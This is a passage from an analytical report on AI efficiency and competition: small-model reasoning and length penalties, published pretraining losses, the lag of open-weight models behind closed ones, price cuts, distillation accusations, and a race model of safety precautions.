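They then held inference compute fixed, so smaller models could make more attempts. On eight simple tasks, a much smaller model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter worked best. When they trained such models to test this, the models beat compute-optimal ones given the same inference compute. The advantage remained after fine-tuning, although overtrained models were harder to fine-tune.

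The formula also shows why more attempts can't make up for a small model indefinitely. Each doubling of k doubles the compute but shrinks only the last term, by the same proportion each time, so the penalties for few parameters and little data remain. The method also assumes there is a way to recognise the right answer. A program can test code, but picking the best of a hundred business plans is much harder. All the models were small and the tasks short, so the result may not carry over to frontier models working on long problems.

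#### Longer chains of thought

The other option is one long attempt, in which the model can check its work and change its approach. RL can teach this only if the model sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the developer samples 64, there is a 94% chance that all of them fail, in which case the model learns nothing useful from the problem. With a 10% success rate, at least one of the 64 will almost certainly succeed. This is a good reason to distil first and use RL afterwards.

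*Sub-Billion Reasoning Didn't Start with RL* reports that very small models often get stuck repeating tokens or giving trivial answers during RL, and that models under 3 billion parameters don't consistently benefit from long reasoning. They do better with shorter examples. This fits the sharply diminishing returns that Prucs and colleagues measured.

### Making the reasoning shorter

If an RL reward depends only on the final answer, nothing discourages a model from writing far more than it needs. A length penalty changes that. In a simple version, the reward is:

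reward = c − λ × T

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, T is the number of tokens, and λ is the penalty per token. With λ = 0.00001, a right answer gets a reward of 0.95 after 5,000 tokens and 0.80 after 20,000, so training favours the shorter solution.

Penalizing a model for each token it uses can teach it to give up on hard problems. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a hard problem takes 20,000 tokens, which carry a penalty of 0.2. If the model gets the problem right 10% of the time, its average reward for trying is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, while a quick wrong guess gets about 0. One remedy is to apply the penalty only to correct answers. The average reward for trying is then 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which is better than guessing.

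Distillation can shorten a model's reasoning without lowering its performance. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that reasoned briefly served as teacher for the base version of the same model. The student's reasoning became shorter and its performance did not drop, although the training gave no reward for correct answers. In *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB*, Malte, Chhabra and colleagues (2026) report that a small Nvidia model built from Gemma 4 E4B had the highest average accuracy on 21 benchmarks among the models they compared, and also wrote the fewest tokens.

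Since easy questions need less reasoning than hard ones, many developers let the user choose an effort level. A developer can train this by stating the level in the prompt and penalizing each token more heavily at low effort. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) plots scores against compute at five levels, from minimal to extra high. Buyers can use such a curve, unlike a single score, to compare a small model at high effort with a larger one at low effort.

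The model can also choose for itself when to reason at length. VideoAuto-R1, which answers questions about videos, first gives a quick answer and reasons further only if its confidence is low. This cut its average response from 149 tokens to 44. The method saves compute only if the confidence estimate is good, and small models are often poor at judging their own answers.

### What small models still lack

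#### Stored facts

None of these methods lets a small model store many more facts. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a looped model with 26.4 billion parameters that runs on a laptop. In tests on a research version, extra passes through the layers improved results on long texts but not on four benchmarks of factual knowledge. The finished model scores about as well on factual knowledge as other models of its size. With search tools, it scores higher than other open-weight models of similar size on tests of web research.

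Sakana AI's *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026) shows the same pattern. The 30-billion-parameter model beat one about four times as large on the average of 25 benchmarks. Its lead came mainly from web research and long documents, which Sakana had trained it for. It improved little on questions it had to answer from memory. The larger model might have won on a different mix of benchmarks.

#### Long tasks

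Small errors add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, with no chance to correct mistakes, finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. A small difference in accuracy that hardly shows on a short test can therefore determine whether a model is useful as an agent.

*Does Reasoning Require Scale?* argues that small models accumulate more errors in long chains of reasoning and are about as confident when wrong as when right. It gives no measurements, and results from newer models have weakened the first point. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of agentic programming, Inkling 2 Mini completed 48.2% of the tasks, the best result for any open-weight model under 100 billion parameters. Small models can now do some long tasks, but Inkling 2 Mini still failed more than half of the benchmark, and a user who can't tell which tasks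 it failed must check all of its work or pass it to a stronger model.

#### Other fields

Training a small model for one kind of reasoning may do little for another. Zhao and colleagues trained copies of their 950-million-parameter model on worked solutions from different subjects:

| Subject of the worked solutions | Mathematics (MATH) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Broad knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
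| Mathematics | 57.4 | 0.0 | 43.1 |
| Programming | 16.2 | 12.0 | 39.9 |
| Science | 23.8 | 3.4 | 45.6 |
| All of them | 57.8 | 13.7 | 43.7 |

The copy trained on mathematics solved no programming problems. Training on all the subjects enabled the model to solve them with almost no loss in mathematics, so a small model can learn several skills, but the developer has to teach each one. Skills are easiest to teach when software can check the answers. For legal advice or medical judgement, developers have no such check to filter synthetic data or reward good attempts, and high scores in mathematics are a poor guide to how well a small model will do in those areas.

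## Do efficiency gains advance the frontier or mainly help others catch up?

Efficiency gains do both. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the two results the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that each developer can train a better model with the same spending on compute.

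In their example, the developer with the most compute reaches some capability X first. After further efficiency gains, a developer with a moderate budget can also train a model with capability X, but by then the developer with the most compute can train a much better one.

How long the follower has to wait depends on the pace of progress. Suppose the leader has R times as much training compute, both developers use the same methods, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. If their budgets stay the same, the follower's delay in years is:

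delay = ln R / ln g

Faster efficiency gains help the follower reach the leader's past capability levels sooner, but don't bring it closer to the current frontier. With a tenth of the leader's compute, the follower is 2.1 years behind if efficiency improves 3× a year, and one year behind if it improves 10× a year. But on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, where capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the gap between the two developers' current models is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of their compute, however fast efficiency improves.

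In practice, developers don't all use the same methods. Distillation lets a follower catch up faster than the formula predicts, while secret methods and methods that work best in very large training runs help the leader.

Scores on the ECI, Epoch AI's combined capability scale, show both effects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024. Google's open-weight Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scored 130.7 nine months later, but OpenAI's o1 had already reached 142.3. The same thing happened in November 2025, when Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1, close to the 146.8 that OpenAI's o3 had scored in April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, also released in November, scored 154.0.

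The best closed model led the best open-weight model by about 5 points in July 2024 and 9 points in November 2025. The uncertainty in individual scores is nearly as large as that change, so the lead may not have grown. But the data show no sign that followers were catching up.

### Frontier models trained with under 10^26 FLOP

These scores don't show whether the leaders stayed ahead by using better methods or just by spending more compute on each model. In December 2026, Anthropic released some evidence on this.

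Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and many used far less (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*; 机器之心, 2026, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*). These compute figures include RL, according to a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that backslashN relayed (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

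"Most" allows for exceptions. Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. The statement is still good evidence of a performance effect, because at least some models that advanced the frontier stayed below that figure, though the strongest may not have.

Kaplan also expects that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, even if it didn't limit its pace of research. Yet the same post calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims can be true because a finished model's training run accounts for only a small part of a developer's compute use.

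A training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly 2% of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. This estimate is based on DeepSeek's V3 training run, which used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and cost $5.6 million by DeepSeek's account. At the same cost per operation, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $170 million. Reinforcement learning can cost more per operation, because chips spend much of their time reading parameters from memory while a model generates its attempts. Even at three times the cost per operation, the run would take up only about 6% of that spending.

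Part of the $8.9 billion paid for serving customers. The rest had to cover several kinds of research as well as the final training runs:

- **Experiments.** A developer that tests 100 ideas, each with 1% of the compute of a full run, has used as much compute as the full run itself. Most of those ideas will probably fail.
- **Synthetic data.** A strong model may have to write many solutions for each one that passes a check.
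- **RL.** The final model's RL counts towards its total, but a developer also has to try out tasks and reward schemes beforehand, and those trials presumably don't count.

RL also gives frontier developers a reason to want small, efficient models. With 10^25 FLOP for generating attempts of 10,000 tokens each, a developer could generate about 5 billion attempts using a model with 100 billion active parameters, or 10 billion using one with half as many. Patel and Han say that frontier developers train their models on up to 100 times as much text as would be compute-optimal, to save inference compute both during RL and when serving customers. Getting more capability from fewer parameters can therefore advance the frontier, though people often discuss it as a way to make cheap models.

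### What pretraining loss shows about size and RL

OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their models in late 2026. OpenAI published first, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Both companies were discussing whether to use loss to set limits on AI development. The figures also help separate what a model gains in pretraining from what it gains afterwards.

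The table compares losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. 机器之心 took the figures from the two companies' charts.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

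OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses are nearly identical. GPT-4.5, a larger model, has a clearly lower loss than either but scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o and 12 points lower than o3. The three Claude Sonnets have the same loss to three decimal places, yet their scores rise by 10.5 points over eight months.

RL and other post-training must account for most of these differences, since the loss is measured before post-training starts. During this period, post-training added more to capability than GPT-4.5's extra size did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, draws a similar conclusion from the full chart, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses even though they came out almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and the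 move to reasoning models.

The advantage of o1 and o3 comes partly from efficiency and partly from using more compute for each answer, since both write long chains of thought. They needed little or no improvement in pretraining, but they are more expensive to run.

The comparison also doesn't show that size has stopped mattering. OpenAI trained o3 to reason with RL but didn't do the same with GPT-4.5, so nobody outside the company knows how well the larger model would have done with the same training. By 2026 Anthropic was improving both stages. An internal model from November 2026 has a loss of 0.225, compared with 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude available to the public, and its AECI is 6.9 points higher. But a lower loss didn't always come with a higher AECI. An internal model from August had a loss of 0.238 and an AECI of 175.8, while Opus 5.5 had a loss of 0.243 and an AECI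 of 177.4.

#### Why the two companies' losses aren't comparable

Claude's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but the two aren't directly comparable as measures of how well the models predict text. OpenAI measured its losses on private code from its own codebase, which Anthropic can't use. The companies also split text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss for each token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

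Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.60. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but both companies would still have to test on the same text.

AECI scores are easier to compare, but the comparison is imperfect because Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with the publicly available settings.

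### Why did OpenAI's loss start falling faster?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's curve two days after its publication, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). METR fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

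If better methods caused this, their effect on performance would be very large. But OpenAI didn't publish the training compute for each model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which is needed to separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs. Without it, several explanations are possible.

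AI systems may have sped up the research. By early 2026 they were doing much of the programming at leading developers and could run and analyse experiments. If so, the acceleration would probably continue, because each new model would help build the next.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks ordinary causes explain most of it. OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements its researchers had saved up, and then trained several larger models in quick succession with compute it already had. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this but argues that METR should have discussed it.

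Averaging the improvement over the whole period makes the acceleration look much smaller. Loss fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, or about 0.057 a year. That is 2.6 times the earlier rate, rather than seven times.

Anthropic's figures fit this explanation too. Its loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Between April and November 2026, it fell by about 0.043 a year if the internal models are included, or 2.4 times as fast. Anthropic's researchers also had AI assistance, so if that were the main cause of OpenAI's sevenfold change, we would expect Anthropic's rate to have risen by closer to the same factor. But these rates come from only a few data points, and Anthropic may have benefited from AI assistance earlier.

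Part of the change may also come from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. Its larger vocabulary tends to split text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, its progress before 2026 was better than the chart suggests. But the switch can't explain the steep fall after the break, which came almost two years later.

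The choice of test text could matter more, because OpenAI measured loss only on code. Training later models on a larger share of code would lower that loss without improving other abilities as much. 机器之心 reports that METR found that progress on the ECI did not speed up nearly as much as the fall in loss. That could be because OpenAI's models had become better mainly at predicting code, or because a given fall in loss adds less capability than it used to.

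A one-off gain from RL is a poor explanation for this particular curve, because the measurement comes before RL. RL could have affected the curve only indirectly, for example if models trained with RL wrote better pretraining text for their successors.

A backlog of research and a burst of larger training runs, perhaps with some help from AI, seem to best explain the sudden break. If so, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog and the spare compute, but if AI assistance is the main cause, it should keep falling at least as fast.

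The difference could soon become important. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, and an internal OpenAI model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. Reaching 0.70 would take two and a half months if the loss fell by 0.156 a year, about seven months at 0.057 a year, and nearly a year and a half at 0.022 a year.

### How much has progress at Anthropic sped up?

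Earlier the same month, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on access to the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up.

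Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic said it redacted the confidential details because they might help its rivals move faster. The company evidently believes that part of its lead depends on knowledge that others could use, and keeping that knowledge secret weakens the access effect.

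In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which is that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale RL later than OpenAI. The capability frontier had sped up in 2024. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared, the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. According to nostalgebraist, that acceleration came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed only in late 2025, so each company sped up once, at different times.

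METR's comparison period ends in October 2025, just before Anthropic's models began improving faster. A late gain from RL would therefore look much the same in METR's data as a gain from AI-assisted research. The difference matters because a company can adopt large-scale RL only once, while AI assistance could keep growing.

The evidence on nostalgebraist's explanation is mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7.6 points higher than its predecessor with no improvement in loss, so Anthropic was already getting a lot from post-training by February 2025. Later that year, it may have expanded RL much further. But a late gain from RL can't explain why Anthropic's pretraining loss also fell faster in 2026.

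Larger model size could also explain part of the speed-up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the data fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had argued against a different explanation, a jump with no change in pace. If dprkay is right, AI assistance and better methods together explain a smaller speed-up than METR's twofold estimate, and model size explains some of the rest.

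The gains from RL may also be narrower than the combined scores suggest. Epoch AI compared four capability measures and found acceleration in all but one, which was based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training has not focused on this kind of work. A developer that relies on RL for its gains may advance the frontier quickly in the areas it trains for and much less elsewhere.

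### Can efficiency research continue without more compute?

If AI systems can do most of the research, efficiency might keep improving quickly even when a developer can't get more chips. That depends on how well extra research labour can replace compute for experiments. Economists often describe such a trade-off with a formula like this:

S = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

S is the speed of research, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is the amount of research labour, human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The higher ρ is, the more easily labour replaces compute. The table shows what happens if AI provides 100 times as much labour while compute stays the same.

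| How well labour replaces compute | ρ | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| Badly | −1 | 2.0 times as fast |
| Moderately | Close to 0 | 10 times as fast |
| Well | 0.5 | 30 times as fast |

In the first case, even unlimited labour could not make research more than twice as fast, because researchers would spend nearly all their time waiting for experiments. In the last case, AI could speed up research greatly using the chips a developer already has.

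There are good reasons to think compute is a serious limit. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains in their study grew with scale, and small experiments can easily miss such methods. Patel and Han point out that much research on model design has served to make larger training runs possible. There would be less of that work to do if compute stopped growing.

Other research needs less compute. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who observes that many past improvements in training data look like ones automated researchers could find by trial and error. An automated researcher could filter a dataset in a new way, train a model on it and check the result. If results from small models are reliable, each test needs little compute. Researchers could also save compute by planning experiments better, finding bugs before a run starts or stopping hopeless runs early.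 But small models benefit more from strict filtering than large ones do, so a developer would still need some large experiments to learn which improvements carry over to large models.

As Forethought notes, past efficiency gains are a poor guide to what a developer could achieve with a fixed supply of chips. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic doesn't settle the question either. If the pace of improvement reflects the speed of research, then with fixed compute, no amount of labour would quite double it in the first row of the table, while doubling it would take 4 times the labour in the middle row and about 3.3 times in the last. But Anthropic almost certainly had more compute in 2026 than before, so even the first row could still be correct. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how developers divide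 up their compute and how much of the research AI does. A record of both over several years would help to separate their effects.

Chinese developers provide the closest thing to a natural experiment, since export controls limit their access to chips. DeepSeek has still made large efficiency gains, including a new attention design that cuts the compute per token for very long texts by almost three quarters, so a shortage of chips doesn't stop efficiency research. But DeepSeek's training compute also grew, with V4-Pro using about three times as much as V3, and the company could learn from methods published by companies with more chips.

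## Do efficient open models make frontier developers move faster and test less?

Efficient open-weight models have helped lower the prices of closed models. There is much weaker evidence that open models make leading developers release models sooner or test them less, partly because those developers also compete hard with one another.

### How far behind are open models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days. For each major open release, Raschka looked up the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index:

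lag = date the open weights came out − date a closed model first reached that score

Several flagship releases were roughly two to six months behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3 its lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared.

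The lag therefore depends on when someone measures it. If a new best open model appears every 100 days and each one starts 64 days behind, the average lag is 114 days. Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the ECI. Its earlier estimate was three months, or 7 points, so the gap has not obviously narrowed.

The lag also depends on the test. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on a different Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Opus 5.5 came out on September 22, which would make the lag 43 days instead of 64. Results on individual benchmarks differ far more. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the release, lists the model at 65.7% on a test of agents that work in a computer terminal, against 66.4% for Opus 5.5. On a test of rebuilding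 whole programs, Kimi scored 31.5, less than half the 65.0 of a closed competitor.

In June, Dborin (2026), founder of the AI company Doubleword, showed in *Prediction* how misleading a single index can be. Dborin extended the trend on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that open models would close the gap on December 3, 2026. Across 18 measures, however, the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months. It had fallen from 15 months to one or two in coding but had grown moderately on most other measures. On December 3, the best open model was still three months behind by Raschka's measure.

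The research firm SemiAnalysis objects to any long trend line because developers train for a benchmark until it is too easy to be useful. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, a closed developer jumps ahead and others then work out how it did so. They find that open models matched each era's first closed model in half the time it took in the era before. That trend rests on only three eras, and matching the first model of an era is easier than matching the best closed model available by then.

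Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate that open models lag by 4.4 months. Mozilla's technology chief has called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, but the estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

All these estimates compare public models, but the leading developers have stronger unreleased ones. According to figures that 机器之心 took from Anthropic's charts, an internal model from September 2026 had an AECI of 181.8. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, scored 179.4. Anthropic's private lead over open models may therefore be about two months longer than its public lead, unless open developers also have stronger unreleased models.

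### Lower prices

The best evidence that frontier developers respond to efficient open models is in their prices. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Luna, a small closed model, on June 26, 2026, at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. On July 30 it cut both prices by 80%. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, points to OpenAI's chart of quality against cost, on which Luna at its old price would have compared unfavorably with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Luna's running costs are unlikely to have fallen by 80% in 34 days, so OpenAI probably gave up much of its profit margin.

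Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) attributes both companies' decisions to competition from China. On September 22, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other. The table gives list prices per million tokens in September and October, from 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic开打“价格战”，同日推出“廉价模型”* (2026) and Willison.

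| Model | Weights | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Closed | $2 | $10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Moonshot had cut its price to a third below Kimi K3's, but this only matched Sol's price. By autumn, an open model was no longer automatically the cheaper choice, at least for customers who buy access from its developer.

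Some of these cuts reflect better efficiency. Opus 5.5's list price is 20% lower than Opus 5's, but 华尔街见闻 reports that it costs about 40% less to use. If both figures are right, the new model uses about a quarter fewer tokens for the same work.

The price cuts had other causes besides open models. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was considering a 75% price cut for its flagship software to counter gains by Claude and cheap Chinese models (Chang, 2026, *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*). Customers were also complaining about their bills, and one chief executive told Axios that the risk of companies switching to cheaper models was "existential" (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*). Open models very likely contributed to the cuts, given OpenAI's comparison with DeepSeek, but nobody has measured how much they mattered compared with the rivalry between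 OpenAI and Anthropic.

The pressure is also smaller than one would expect from usage figures. Mozilla estimates that open models handle about a third of AI use but earn 4% of the revenue, so closed models earn about twelve times as much for the same amount of use. Many companies also have trouble deploying open models. In Mozilla's survey, 51% of organisations that adopted open models got them into production, compared with 63% for closed ones, which the report attributes to tools and trust rather than capability, according to Business Standard (2026).

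### Do open models speed up the leaders?

A cheap rival could also make leaders release models earlier, copy its methods, attract more investment or win political support for moving faster.

#### Earlier releases

The best-known case is OpenAI's response to R1, the open reasoning model that DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. A week later, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, praised R1 on X and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI launched o3-mini on January 31, but Altman had already said on January 17 that it was a couple of weeks away. His later post is good evidence that OpenAI wanted to respond quickly, but gives little reason to think that o3-mini came out any sooner.

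R1 posed little commercial threat at the time. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used it for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic's revenue depends on. If open models do lead frontier developers to release models earlier, the effect should therefore be easier to see in 2026.

Close release dates don't show that an open model made a frontier developer move faster. The clearest case of close timing that year involved two closed developers, which both launched rival models on September 22. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, asks whether this is a race to the bottom. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 within weeks of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a frontier model takes months to train, so the work must have begun well before. To show that an open model sped up a release, researchers would need the developer's earlier schedule, which developers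 rarely publish.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives another reason for the faster pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems are helping to build their successors. Rival open models would have made little difference to that.

#### Published methods

DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their designs in detail, so closed developers can use any idea that works. This very plausibly saves the leaders some research, but outsiders can't confirm it because the leaders say so little about their own models. SemiAnalysis describes ideas mostly moving the other way, with others reverse-engineering a closed developer's advances.

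#### Investment

In January 2025, investors briefly took R1 as a sign that AI would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day. But within two weeks, Alphabet and Amazon announced planned capital spending of about $75 billion and $100 billion for the year, more than they had spent in 2024.

Investors also kept funding the leading developers in 2026. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on November 19. Moonshot had published the weights of K3.1 Pro two weeks earlier. Competition from open models has clearly not left frontier developers short of money. It is harder to tell whether it has increased their spending by making them want a larger lead.

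#### Political alarm

In American politics, people cite China's success with open models to argue for opposite policies. In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In an essay from the same month, the researcher Nathan Lambert expected a clash, or even a ban on frontier open models (Lambert, 2026, in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*). Amazon still published Ergo's weights on December 1.

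Alarm about China can also weaken support for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for slower development but rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". So fear of Chinese progress affects what leaders are willing to propose. That fear would probably exist even if the Chinese models were closed, but open weights make the progress much easier to see.

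### Could open models slow the frontier down?

Cheap open models could also reduce frontier developers' profits, which pay for research. Cloutier and colleagues describe the worry that customers will come to treat models as interchangeable, which would be disastrous for those developers' margins. A developer that has to sell tokens near cost has less to spend on its next model and on safety.

This had not yet happened to Anthropic by late 2026. Mowshowitz calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and $131 billion on hand. But those accounts mostly predate the price cuts, and the company's compute commitments total roughly $800 billion. A long price war could still force it to choose between funding research and meeting those commitments.

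Followers may depend on leaders' model outputs as well as their ideas. In early 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In material published with its September 2025 *Nature* article on R1, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages used to train its base model may have contained some.

Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and outsiders can't check its account records.

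If the counts are right, distillation could have saved these companies a lot of work on reasoning and agent skills, but it can't account for their efficient designs or most of their training text. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to teach smaller models to reason like R1, so Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would be plenty for a serious post-training effort, while 150,000 would be enough for a modest one. Pretraining takes far more text. At 5,000 tokens each, Moonshot's exchanges would come to 17 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of a 15-trillion-token training run.

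Moonshot's lag at release fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 days for K3.1 Pro. The company attributes its latest gains to its own work, saying on its Kimi blog that K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training compute, mostly for RL across hundreds of fields. This explanation is credible, but it doesn't rule out that rivals' outputs helped Moonshot prepare the RL tasks. Specialists still disagree about how much distillation contributes, a question Lambert (2026) discussed with a researcher from Epoch AI in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*.

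The effect of a slowdown by leading developers depends on how much followers copy them. If followers rely heavily on copying, they will slow down too. Anthropic said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If followers can make the same advances alone, a leader that pauses will see its lead shrink every day.

### What does a race model predict about safety?

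The best-known mathematical model of the problem is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

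A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone can see everyone else's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up won't cut corners as long as the second number is at least as large as the first, and the safest level at which the leader still wins is:

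s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

If full precautions would delay a team by six months, a leader with a three-month lead has Δ = 0.5. If hostility between teams is e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 50%, or 25% if its lead shrinks to six weeks. Halving e to 0.5 raises the safety level with a three-month lead to 100%, the same effect as doubling the lead.

In this version, an efficient open model lowers safety only if it becomes the runner-up. If OpenAI and Anthropic are a few weeks apart and the best open model is three months behind, the leader's choice depends only on its closed rival.

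The result changes if no team knows any capability, including its own. With n teams and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and μ, each team chooses:

s = μ/(n × e), again up to 1

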